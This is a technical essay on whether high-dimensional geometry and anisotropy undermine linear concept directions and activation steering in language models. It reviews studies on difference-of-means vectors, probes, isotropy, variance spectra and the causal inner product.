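# Does high-dimensional geometry undermine linear concept directions and steering?

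## Concept directions and high-dimensional geometry

Activation steering is a family of methods that change a neural network's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it. In the simplest version, a researcher finds a vector inside the network that seems to represent a concept, such as positive sentiment, and adds it to the network's internal state. The method takes little compute and often works. It assumes that concepts can be represented as vectors in a space of several thousand dimensions. The geometric objection is that intuitions from two dimensions fail in such a space, and that steering, or the evidence for it, therefore fails too.

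### From example sentences to a steering vector

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, called the activation h, for each token at each layer. The dimension d is the number of entries in h, which is 768 in GPT-2 small (2019) and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each token has one running vector across the layers, called the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's input embedding, and every attention or feed-forward block adds its output to the vector.

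Sentiment is a convenient example because Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) carried out the whole procedure for it in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They generated short film reviews from a template, each with two positive or two negative words, and recorded the residual stream at the adjective. The simplest direction to compute from such data is the difference of means, μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average activation for the positive examples and μ₀ is the average for the negative ones. Dividing this difference by its length gives a unit vector s, the concept direction.

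They also trained a linear probe, a classifier that scores an activation h by w·h + b and labels it positive when the score exceeds zero. Its weights w, rescaled to unit length, are another candidate for the direction. They used three other methods as well, for a total of five. In GPT-2 small's first layer, the difference of means and the probe had a cosine of 0.991, where 1 means parallel and 0 perpendicular. The least similar pair among the five had a cosine of 0.726, and none of the five had a cosine above 0.024 with a random direction. All five methods used the same small set of adjectives, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent searches would be.

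Additive steering replaces h with h + αs, where α sets the strength. Tigges and colleagues started from a glowing review and added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction. The continuations grew steadily more negative and stayed mostly coherent. The researchers were wary of pushing activations outside the range the model normally produces, so they relied more on a gentler test that replaced only the component of h along s with its value from a prompt of opposite sentiment. When s was the difference of means, this reversed Pythia 1.4B's predicted sentiment in 81.8% of the template reviews but only 17.4% of phrases from real reviews. The rates for a random direction were 0% and 0.6%. A direction optimised for such reversals reached 53.5% on the real phrases, so the best direction depended on the task.

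The strength α has no natural unit. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports that, in the middle layers examined, the average variance per coordinate within a class was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. Sadeghi and Becker therefore scaled every push by the length of the activation it acted on.

### Stored, readable, changeable

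The underlying idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that the papers used it to mean different things. For steering, we need to separate three claims.

The claim that a model represents concepts as linear directions can mean three things. The first is that an activation stores features as a sum of vectors. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) writes this as h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ, where h is the activation, zᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present, and aᵢ is that feature's representation vector. The second is that a feature can be read from the activation, meaning that some probe vector bᵢ exists for which bᵢ·h is close to zᵢ. The third is that adding a multiple of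 some vector to h makes the concept stronger in the model's output, preferably without disturbing other concepts.

A representation can store a feature that no linear probe can detect. Suppose a single coordinate holds two features, at most one of which is present at a time, and one contributes 1 while the other contributes 2. The coordinate then equals 0, 1 or 2, and a lookup table recovers both features perfectly. But no linear probe can detect the feature that contributes 1, because its value lies between the other two. A linear probe works only if it is nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of the other features likely to be present, so the model must meet a condition on how it arranges those vectors, beyond storing the features recoverably.

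Even if the condition holds, the vector that reads a concept can be the wrong one to add. Garg and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two vectors with the features "cat" and "happy". In a small numerical version of their example, "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) then reads "cat" exactly, since its dot product with (1, 1) is zero, and the probe (0, 1) reads "happy" exactly. Adding the "cat" representation vector raises "cat" by 1 and leaves "happy" unchanged, while adding the "cat" probe raises "cat" by 2 and lowers "happy" by 1.

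Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, trace this to displacements and probe weights being different kinds of object. If someone records one coordinate in centimetres instead of metres, a displacement along that coordinate becomes a hundred times larger, while a probe's weight on it must become a hundred times smaller to give the same reading. Both objects are lists of d numbers, but treating them as the same vector requires choosing an inner product, which defines lengths and angles.

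In real models, the direction that best detects a concept can differ from the one that best steers it. Sadeghi and Becker built a continuous family of directions running from a probe-like one, which corrects for the variance within each class, to the plain difference of means. They compared these directions in three language models at an equal disturbance to unrelated text. The best probes scored a random example with the concept higher than a random one without it 96–98% of the time, against 60–89% for the difference of means. Steering worked best closer to the difference of means for both truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means, but for sentiment it steered about as well.

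A concept may also be readable from a model's representations without being used by the model. Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation from its use, since a probe can find information that no later layer depends on. The probe may also have found something that only correlates with the concept. In work on robot-control models, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) distinguishes success on familiar data, which a correlate can produce, from success after someone deliberately changes the inputs that determine the feature. Steerability is a further requirement beyond both.

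A model's output may depend on only a small part of the activation space. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measured how sensitive four models' outputs were to small movements of the activation. The sensitivity was spread over the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the dimension, and those directions changed with the context. Even when a model uses a direction, steering is not guaranteed to control its output. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a readable direction on medical tasks that the model apparently depended on, since erasing it reduced performance by 3.6 percentage points, yet adding a fixed vector did not correct the model's errors.

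A vector can also steer a model without being decodable, at least by one method. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes vectors that induced a task with over 90% accuracy, although decoding them with the model's own output matrix produced incoherent words. A trained probe might have decoded them better, so the result is narrower than the title suggests.

Links between these claims can be proved, given enough assumptions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, showed that if all word pairs for a concept ("king" and "queen", "man" and "woman") differ along one common direction, that direction also serves as a probe. They also defined a companion vector that, when added, changes the concept without affecting other concepts that can vary freely. A suitable inner product converts one vector into the other, provided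 that such an inner product exists and there are enough of these other concepts to span the space. Their model covers only the final layer, where activations meet the output vocabulary directly. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments usually find steering most effective in the middle layers, which the proofs do not cover.

### Lengths and angles in many dimensions

Most geometric arguments about steering start from two facts about random vectors. Let g be a vector whose d coordinates are independent draws from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1). Its squared length is the sum of d squared coordinates, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). Taking the square root divides small deviations from d by about 2√d, so the length is close to √d, with a spread of about √(2d)/(2√d) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

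The spread in length does not grow with the dimension. At d = 4,096, a typical length is 64, give or take 0.71, or about 1%. Nearly all such vectors lie in a thin shell, and hardly any lie near the origin, even though the density is highest there. This is an example of concentration of measure. *Blessing of dimensionality* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2018) recounts that on a high-dimensional sphere, any function that changes only gradually from point to point is close to its average at nearly every point.

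The other fact is about angles. Let u and v be independent random unit vectors, with every direction equally likely. Rotating the whole space doesn't change angles, so we can rotate it until v equals (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine of the angle between u and v is then u₁, the first coordinate of u.

- Since u₁ and −u₁ are equally likely, the mean cosine is 0.
- Since u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d² = 1 and all coordinates have the same distribution, the mean of u₁² is 1/d.
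- The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d.

The root-mean-square cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is 1/√d. In three dimensions this is 0.58, so no angle would be surprising, but at d = 4,096 it is only about 0.016. The result holds even if only one of the vectors is random, so it also applies when a fixed concept direction is compared with a random one. For GPT-2 small, the value is 0.036. Tigges and colleagues found cosines of at most 0.024 between their sentiment directions and a random one in that model, which is within the range expected by chance.

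Two random directions are thus usually nearly perpendicular, so even a small cosine can be unlikely to arise by chance. At d = 4,096, a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero. Gorban and Tyukin bound the probability of a cosine of size ε or more by 2·exp(−dε²/2), which in this case is below three in a billion. The same bound implies that far more than d directions can all be nearly perpendicular to one another.

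### Anisotropy

Both derivations assume that all directions are equally likely, which high dimensionality alone does not guarantee. For example, if a million activations lay on a single line through the origin of a 4,096-dimensional space, every pair would have a cosine of 1 or −1.

Anisotropy is an uneven spread of vectors over directions. It can come from a mean activation μ far from the origin, from a few directions of high variance, or from both. The average of hhᵀ over activation vectors h equals μμᵀ + Σ, where Σ is the covariance matrix. The distribution is isotropic when this sum is a multiple of the identity matrix.

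A nonzero mean μ moves the typical cosine between activations away from zero. If μ accounts for half of the average squared length, and the remaining variation spreads over many directions, two unrelated activations have a cosine near 0.5. Uneven variance across directions widens the scatter of the cosines. After subtracting the mean, the effective dimension is roughly (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal axes. If the effective dimension is 100 in a space of 4,096, cosines between independent activations have a standard deviation of about 0.1, compared with 0.016 if the variance were equal in all directions. For Gaussian data, the relative spread in length rises from 1% to about 7%.

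There is little reason to expect the coordinates in a trained network to be independent, because all the coordinates at a layer are computed from the same text by the same earlier layers, and the properties of text are correlated. Concept directions are even less like random draws, because researchers compute them from chosen examples. The values √d and 1/√d are baselines, and how closely a given model follows them has to be measured.

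### Where geometry could do harm

The extracted direction s can be inaccurate. Sampling error in a difference of means is largest along the directions where activations vary most, so with few examples, a handful of these directions can tilt s away from the concept. A consistent difference in topic or length between the two sets of examples also biases s, and more data will not remove this bias.

A concept direction may be sound even when the evidence offered for it is uninformative. A cosine of 0.01 between two concept directions doesn't show that they are independent, because most random pairs at d = 4,096 are also nearly orthogonal. Similarly, high probe accuracy on the training examples may reflect only their small number, since a hyperplane can separate up to d + 1 points in general position however they are labeled, even by coin flips.

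Adding the vector can cause other problems. The squared length of h + αs is ‖h‖² + 2α(h·s) + α², which exceeds ‖h‖² whenever s is perpendicular to h, so a large α can produce lengths that never occurred in later layers' inputs during training. Steering can also affect unrelated features. When a model stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, their directions must overlap, so moving along one can shift the readings of others even when the length stays normal.

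A constant shift also assumes that the two classes have the same shape. Adding μ₁ − μ₀ to every negative example moves the negative mean exactly onto the positive one, but it doesn't change the cluster's shape or spread, so the shifted examples may not resemble any real positive example. Finally, some concepts do not lie along a line. Lee and colleagues list studies that found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside language models. Moving in a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes through points inside the circle that don't correspond to any day.

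## Anisotropy and the extraction of a concept direction

### A shared offset and a few high-variance directions

Suppose every activation is the sum of a shared vector m, of length 10, and a vector of its own, of length 5. Take two activations from unrelated texts, u = m + a and v = m + b, with m, a and b perpendicular to one another. Then u·v = m·m = 100, each activation has squared length 100 + 25 = 125, and their cosine is 100/125 = 0.8. The shared vector gives the two activations a high cosine similarity even though the texts have nothing in common.

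This kind of anisotropy does not affect the difference of means. If the positive examples average m + p and the negative ones m + q, where m is the shared offset, the difference is (m + p) − (m + q) = p − q. The offset cancels exactly, whatever its length, so there is no need to estimate it. A raw cosine still includes the offset, so anyone comparing activations by cosine should first subtract the average activation from both vectors. This step, called mean-centring, reduces the cosine in the example from 0.8 to 0.

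A few high-variance directions cause a different problem. Suppose the constant m is replaced with a direction along which half the activations sit at +10 and half at −10, for reasons unrelated to the concept. Two random activations then have a cosine of 0.8 or −0.8, equally often. The average cosine is already 0, and mean-centring changes nothing. The difference of means cancels this variation only on average. With n examples per class, the two sample means differ along the direction by chance, with a standard deviation of 10√(2/n). With eight examples per class, this is 5, enough noise to hide a concept that separates the classes by 2. With a thousand, it falls to 0.45, and the same separation is well above the noise.

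Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, measured how many examples it takes to estimate a concept direction in real models. They had language models write 1,000 matched pairs of stories for each of 1,036 contrasts, such as admitting an error versus hiding it, and computed the difference of means in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Vectors from two separate sets of eight stories per side had a median cosine of 0.39–0.47. With 128 stories per side the cosine was 0.91–0.93, and it was above 0.99 for vectors from the two halves of the full set.

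Ordinary sampling error accounts for most of this. If the true difference has squared length D² and the sampling error has total variance E/n, two independent estimates from n stories each have a cosine of about D²/(D² + E/n). With E fitted to the eight-story results, the formula predicts a cosine of 0.91–0.93 for 128 stories, which is what Scherbakov and colleagues found. It also implies that an eight-story vector has a cosine of only about 0.66 with the true direction. Such vectors still ranked an unseen story with the concept above one without it 81–93% of the time, so good classification takes far fewer stories than an accurate estimate of the direction.

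### The narrow cone

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) made anisotropy a standard topic. It measured the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words in different sentences for three early language models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. In an isotropic space, this average would be 0. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer. Only ELMo's input layer, which builds vectors from spelling without any context, was isotropic.

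Ethayarajh described the vectors as occupying a narrow cone and concluded that cosines should be compared with a baseline. If two occurrences of the same word have a cosine of 0.95, they seem nearly identical. But if pairs of random words in that layer average 0.99, the two occurrences are less similar than an average random pair. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random-word average from the similarities in that layer.

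A handful of coordinates can produce the high cosine similarities associated with a narrow cone, even if the rest of the space has not narrowed. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, 2021) describes two studies that found very large values in the same two coordinates of almost every BERT vector. Such coordinates are called outlier dimensions. A difference of means cancels an outlier dimension whose value is nearly constant, because it is only an offset, but mean-centring does not remove the variance of one whose value changes widely from token to token. The paper also cites evidence that BERT-like vectors form clusters, and that the vectors within a cluster are spread fairly evenly over directions.

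### Why transformers become anisotropic

One explanation for anisotropy is word frequency. A language model learns by raising the score of the token that comes next and lowering the scores of all others. A rare token is almost never next, so training repeatedly pushes its vector in much the same direction, and the vectors of all rare tokens drift together. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) summarises the support for this account. This includes a 2021 result in which subtracting the average vector left the representations almost perfectly isotropic, so nearly all of their anisotropy was a shared offset.

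Godey and colleagues then looked for anisotropy where rare tokens could not be the cause. Language models that read and predict single characters or bytes were at least as anisotropic as ordinary ones. So were transformers trained on sound, with an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer of every speech model tested. Most of the image transformers were also anisotropic, but MiT was close to isotropic and ViT had low cosines in all layers. Convolutional image networks, except ResNet-50, were mostly isotropic.

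They also tested whether the offset explains the cosines in models that process data other than text, by checking whether layers with a longer average vector have a higher average cosine. This was true in many transformers, but in the speech models HuBERT and Whisper-base the two were not significantly correlated, so mean-centring may not be enough for those models.

Godey and colleagues attribute anisotropy to self-attention, in which each token draws information from others. Self-attention compares a token's query vector with other tokens' key vectors by dot product, and large dot products let the token concentrate on a few of them. When the researchers added a common offset to the inputs of an untrained transformer block, attention became more concentrated. In checkpoints from a BERT training run, the average query and the average key moved into parallel or opposite directions while attention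 sharpened. Training that rewards sharp attention could therefore create the offset as a by-product.

The title's claim is too strong, given the near-isotropic image transformers in the same study. Self-attention also isn't necessary for anisotropy, since *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 between the internal states of Mamba-130M, a language model without self-attention. The direction of attention doesn't explain much either. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) tested whether letting a Llama model attend to later words as well as earlier ones would reduce anisotropy, and the average similarity rose instead.

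*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of anisotropy in training dynamics. It assumes that activations near a typical point lie close to a curved surface. An activation a small distance t from that point is displaced by about t along the surface and, because of the curvature, by about t² perpendicular to it. A linear layer's weight update is an error signal multiplied by the layer's input, so updates along the surface are larger by a factor of about 1/t. The layer then responds more to those directions, which tilts later gradients further towards them, and the imbalance grows.

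To test this, they took checkpoints of ten language models, found the main directions of variation in early activations and measured how much of the training gradient fell along them. These directions usually received far more gradient than an equal number of perpendicular ones, often ten times as much or more. The effect was generally strongest early in training. Some of it is built into the measurement, because a gradient contains the activation as a factor and so tends to be large wherever activations vary a lot. The result therefore supports the feedback loop better than the proposed curvature explanation for how the loop starts.

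Their account also includes the claim that frequent tokens stay close to their typical position. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens did move less between checkpoints (the correlation between frequency and movement was about −0.5). In two EuroBERT models, the correlations were −0.2 and +0.1.

### Measuring and correcting it

A model can look extremely anisotropic by one measure and hardly so by another. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) reports two such measures for the input embeddings of six recent language models.

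| Model | Average cosine before centring | Length of the average vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Shravan calls GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times as anisotropic as the other models, excluding SmolLM2, but its average cosine is one of the lower ones. For embeddings of similar length, the average cosine is the squared length of the mean embedding (the offset) divided by the squared length of a typical embedding. A cosine of 0.05 with an offset of 22 therefore implies embeddings roughly 100 long. The offset is large in absolute terms but small relative to the embeddings, so its length means little without theirs.

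Bernas and colleagues review further disagreements of this kind. Several popular isotropy scores are brittle, and perfect isotropy can conflict with the clusters that a linear classifier needs. One 2024 study found that preserving or even increasing anisotropy during training often improved performance.

Attempts to remove anisotropy through training have had poor results. Ding and colleagues applied three correction methods to BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on language-understanding tasks, and found a statistically significant improvement in only two cases, both with RoBERTa. In translation, the method that made the output embeddings almost perfectly isotropic lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 26.2 to 22.9 for English to Romanian and from 22.8 to 16.3 for German to English.

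These failures don't count against mean-centring vectors before comparing them by cosine, because Ding and colleagues changed the model itself during fine-tuning, while centring changes only how a researcher analyses vectors the model has already computed. Centring is unnecessary when the concept direction is a difference of means.

### What the subtraction leaves behind

The unwanted vector cancels exactly only if it is the same in both classes, and a well-matched dataset comes close to this. Scherbakov and colleagues gave a model the same stories in five prompt formats, some of which began with a sentence naming both sides of the contrast. That sentence was identical for the two sides, so its contribution should cancel, and the vectors from different formats had average cosines between 0.92 and 0.97.

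Cancellation is incomplete when context changes how the model represents the contrast itself. In the same study, the difference vector between the two sides differed slightly in Mandarin stories from the one in Russian, Spanish, German and English stories. This discrepancy was 9–12% as long as the overall concept vector in the middle layers of the Qwen model, and part of it was common to many concepts.

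An unbalanced dataset does much more damage. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, sorted the examples for ten concepts by topic and built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of examples from a single topic. They computed each concept's direction as its class mean minus the average of all class means. With the skewed set, this direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.306, down from 0.565 with the natural mix. Deleting the known topic component raised the score to 0.583.

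The error here comes from the choice of examples, and mean-centring cannot correct it because the skewed topic is not common to all classes. Xenos and colleagues look for directions along which the target class spreads widely around the overall mean and the other classes do not, and keep only the part of the mean difference that lies in those directions. On the skewed set, this reduced the cosine with the topic direction to 0.071 and gave a score of 0.543, without any topic labels. It also outperformed the plain difference of means in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark they tested.

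### Where concept directions lie in the variance spectrum

Sampling error and unbalanced topics do the most harm along high-variance directions, so it matters whether concepts lie along them. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026), the most extensive study of this question, concludes that models encode word-level concepts mostly in low-variance directions.

Acharya and colleagues computed their variance spectrum from the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for each vocabulary token. The matrix has one row γ(w) per token w. They averaged γ(w)γ(w)ᵀ over tokens, added a small multiple of the identity, and ordered the eigenvectors u₁, …, u_d of the resulting matrix by decreasing eigenvalue. The spectrum therefore describes the spread of the vocabulary's output vectors, which may differ from the spread of activations.

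A unit concept vector v has energy (v·uᵢ)² along the i-th eigenvector uᵢ, and these energies sum to 1. For each k, C(k) is the total energy of v along the first k eigenvectors, and V(k) is the share of the total variance along them. The plot of C against V is a diagonal line if v's energy along each eigenvector is proportional to the variance there. The Gini deviation is the signed area between the curve and the diagonal. It is negative when the high-variance directions hold a smaller share of the concept's energy than of the variance.

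The Gini deviation was computed for 27 concepts in 17 language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The concepts covered verb forms, grammar, meaning and translation. Each was defined by a set of word pairs, and its direction was the average difference between the two words' final-layer activations. The Gini deviation averaged −0.282 and was negative in all 17 models, ranging from −0.076 in OLMoE to −0.436 in SmolLM2. Fifteen further categories of meaning gave nearly the same average, −0.278, and centring the matrix rows hardly changed the result.

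Random directions also produce negative scores. A random unit vector has the same expected energy, 1/d, along every eigenvector, so the top 10% of eigenvectors account for about 10% of its energy, compared with roughly 26% to 52% of the variance in these models. The curve for a random vector therefore runs well below the diagonal. Acharya and colleagues found scores of −0.16 to −0.28 for random directions, depending on the model.

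The informative comparison is with random directions in the same model. Concept directions scored lower than these in 13 of the 17 models, by 0.082 on average, which is less than a third of the headline figure. The exceptions were the two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE. If each model had an even chance of showing this result, at least 13 of the 17 would show it about 2.5% of the time. But all nine models in the Qwen family showed it, compared with four of the other eight. The effect looks solid for Qwen but varies among the other models.

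Acharya and colleagues worried that subtraction itself might produce the pattern, since the difference between two related words removes whatever they share, including any shared high-variance component. They repeated the measurement with two methods that do not subtract:

- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary directions that best matched the concepts scored between −0.193 and −0.276 in two Gemma models and a Llama model.
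- Linear probes scored −0.167 in Llama-3.2-3B and −0.185 in Qwen2.5-3B. In Gemma-2-9B they failed to learn most of the concepts, so the researchers excluded them.

All of these scores fall inside the range for random directions. For Qwen2.5-3B the random baseline is −0.175, almost the same as the probe's score. The agreement among the three methods shows that none of them favours high-variance directions, but not that the two extra methods find concepts in low-variance directions more often than expected by chance.

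The output vocabulary provides better evidence against a subtraction artefact. Acharya and colleagues subtracted the unembedding row for one word of a pair from the row for the other, then averaged the differences over pairs. In the four models they tested most closely, these averages scored between +0.046 and +0.103, while differences between random tokens scored between −0.071 and −0.124. Subtraction therefore does not force a negative score, and concepts in the output vocabulary align more with high-variance directions than random token differences do.

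The same word pairs thus give opposite results in the vocabulary and in the activations. Acharya and colleagues suggest that the network rotates concepts out of the high-variance directions as it processes context. The average score was −0.009 at the input embeddings, −0.171 after the first layer and −0.277 at the last. The random baseline is near −0.20, so most of that change is a move from a preference for high-variance directions to no preference. The rest, from about −0.20 to −0.277, is avoidance of those directions, which was absent in four models.

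### The matched-spectrum test of whitening

Acharya and colleagues found this result incidentally while testing whitening with the unembedding matrix, which rescales the eigenvectors so that all have equal variance. The causal inner product that Park and colleagues proposed for comparing concept directions is based on this whitening. If the matrix's eigenvectors carry real information about concepts, whitening should help transfer a concept direction from one language to another.

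One study rotated one language's concept vectors onto another's without whitening, with whitening, and with a control that kept the true eigenvalues but assigned them to random perpendicular directions. Over 17 models and four language pairs, real whitening did better than plain rotation in 50.3% of cases, and the control did so in 51.0%. Neither rate differs meaningfully from 50%, and the two did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.95). At least for this task, the specific axes that whitening corrects made no difference.

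### Steering with high- and low-variance components

If concepts have components in both parts of the spectrum, a researcher could choose which component to add. Acharya and colleagues took two components of each concept vector, one along the top 10% of eigenvectors and one along the bottom 10%. They added one or the other at four layers and measured how much the model's perplexity rose on ten Wikipedia passages. Higher perplexity means the model assigns lower probability to the actual text.

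The sweep covered five models at six strengths. Large strengths severely degraded the models whichever component was added. In Mistral-7B, one setting raised perplexity by 18,000% for the high-variance component and 59,000% for the low-variance one. The researchers therefore kept only the settings in which both increases stayed below 1,000%, which left 13 of 30. The difference between the components was statistically significant in seven of these, and in all seven the high-variance component raised perplexity more. In Llama-3.1-8B at strength 5, for example, it raised perplexity by 383%, against 223% for the low-variance component. In Gemma-2-2B at strength 20, the increases were 4.8% and 1.8%.

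The seven settings come from four models. Mistral-7B had one usable setting, which showed no significant difference, and Qwen2.5-3B showed a significant reversal at a strength the researchers had excluded. They chose the 1,000% limit after seeing the results and did not correct for the 30 comparisons. A stricter limit of 100% left five significant settings, all in the same direction.

Less damage is an advantage only if the steering still works, and the study does not show whether the low-variance component changes the concept as strongly as the full vector. Acharya and colleagues propose that the damage differs because high-variance directions carry grammar. In six of eight models, classifiers identified English parts of speech slightly better from the high-variance directions, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Both Qwen 2.5 models showed the reverse, as did both models tested on Chinese.

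### The spectrum of the activations

The spectrum of the activations themselves is more relevant to extraction, and the evidence on it conflicts. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors to make a language model imitate a version of itself trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One fixed vector per layer recovered over 85% of the improvement on most tasks. On science questions, only 1–2% of the vectors' energy lay in the top 10% of the activations' principal components, where a random direction would have 10%. This is a much stronger tendency away from high-variance directions than in *Concepts Whisper*, and Cai and colleagues measured it against the right baseline. But they optimised these vectors for problem-solving, so the finding may not apply to a mean-difference vector for sentiment or honesty.

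Scherbakov and colleagues found the opposite for differences of means. In Qwen3-8B, activations varied more from token to token along these concept vectors than along random directions. At block 10, the feed-forward output cancelled 34% of a small push along a typical random direction but only 19% of one along a typical concept vector. It cancelled almost exactly the same share of a push along principal components with variance similar to that of the concept vectors. The middle layers therefore cancel less of a push along a direction in which activations already vary more.

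The concepts also differ. Scherbakov and colleagues contrasted whole stories, in which a theme such as compassion affects many tokens, and measured variance on stories of the same kind. Acharya and colleagues contrasted single words and used the vocabulary's spectrum. The results can both be true, and neither justifies a general rule that concepts lie in low-variance directions.

Angles can also mislead here. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that, at the final layer, the direction that determines the predicted token lies 73° to 82° from the main axes of variance, and calls this nearly orthogonal. In several thousand dimensions, a random direction lies within about a degree or two of 90° from any single axis. An angle of 73° is therefore a sign of alignment, unless it is measured against a subspace of many axes.

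### Extracting directions by principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most, and steering methods often use it in place of a difference of means. Whether it finds the concept depends on what else varies. When a pool contains equal numbers of positive and negative examples, its covariance is the within-class covariance plus ¼δδᵀ, where δ is the difference between the class means. In the earlier example, where the classes lie 2 apart, the concept contributes a variance of 1. The unrelated direction contributes 100, so PCA returns that direction first, however many examples there are. The difference of means, by contrast, converges on δ as the sample grows.

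Pairing the examples helps. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, implements two versions of PCA for pairs, one of which subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members. If a pair differs by d, this leaves d/2 and −d/2. PCA then diagonalises ¼(δδᵀ + Cov(d)), where δ is the mean of the differences and Cov(d) is their covariance across pairs. The concept is the first component when the differences vary across pairs by less than the size of their mean, which is plausible if the pairs are matched for topic. If they are unmatched, the unrelated direction in the example has a variance of 200 in Cov(d), compared with 4 for the concept.

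The other version applies PCA to the differences d directly. Standard PCA first subtracts the average of its inputs, which here is δ. This leaves only Cov(d), which describes how the differences vary from pair to pair. Users therefore need to switch centring off, and this version then gives the same direction as the midpoint version. Both versions return an axis without a sign, so *EasySteer* orients it by checking which class projects further along it.

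Measured results favor the difference of means less clearly than this algebra does. Xenos and colleagues compared it with a method that subtracts the negative mean from the positive examples and takes their main singular vector. That vector mixes δ with the variance inside the positive class, and on Gemma-2-9B it steered slightly worse than the difference of means on all four benchmarks. But another method, which uses the leading principal components of the positive class alone, often did better than the difference of means. It scored 79.6 against 75.2 for personality traits in Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.53 against 0.48 on general concepts in Gemma. It did worse for personality traits in Gemma, 72.7 against 77.2. Its successes may arise because examples of a concept express it to different degrees, which makes the concept itself a major source of variance within its class.

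Acharya and colleagues warn that PCA plots and low-rank approximations can miss concepts. This is true even if concepts don't tend to avoid high-variance directions, because a concept spread evenly over the space would lose 90% of its squared length when projected onto the top 10% of components. One can check how much a particular concept loses by projecting the difference of means onto the k retained components and comparing the remaining share of its squared length with k/d, the share that a random direction would keep.

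## What orthogonality between concept directions proves

Researchers often compare the angles between concept directions. If the directions for gender and language are perpendicular, the model seems to represent them independently, and steering one should not change the other. Park and colleagues based a theory of linear representation on such right angles, and a follow-up extended it to hierarchies of concepts. Critics then found the same right angles among categories of random words.

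### The causal inner product

In this theory, a text x has a final activation λ(x), each token y has an output vector γ(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). A concept is defined by counterfactual pairs, which differ only in that concept. For example, "king" and "queen" differ only in gender. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other. Gender and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word's translation cannot be both French and Russian.

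This definition leaves out many concepts that people want to steer. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no matching pair of tokens and that a single pair can fit several concepts. "King" and "queen", for example, are also ranks in a deck of cards.

A more basic difficulty is that the training objective does not determine the angles between output vectors. In the earlier example of "cat" and "happy", the two probes were (1, −1) and (0, 1), with a cosine of −0.71. If we replace every output vector (p, q) with (p, p + q) and every activation (r, s) with (r − s, s), the dot products between output vectors and activations stay the same, so the predictions do too. But the probes, which change in the same way as output vectors, become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. *Gauge Freedom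 and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) shows the same thing in an image classifier, where changes of coordinates distorted cosines and reshuffled nearest neighbours without changing the network's function.

Park and colleagues therefore looked for an inner product uᵀMv that makes every pair of causally separable concepts perpendicular, and called it the causal inner product. They required the right angles rather than discovering them. Victor Veitch, one of the three researchers, describes orthogonality in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* as a desideratum that they put in.

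Such an inner product links a concept's probe to its steering vector, as described earlier. In the example, the steering vectors for "cat" and "happy" were (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the change of coordinates turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the new coordinates, each concept's probe and steering vector are the same.

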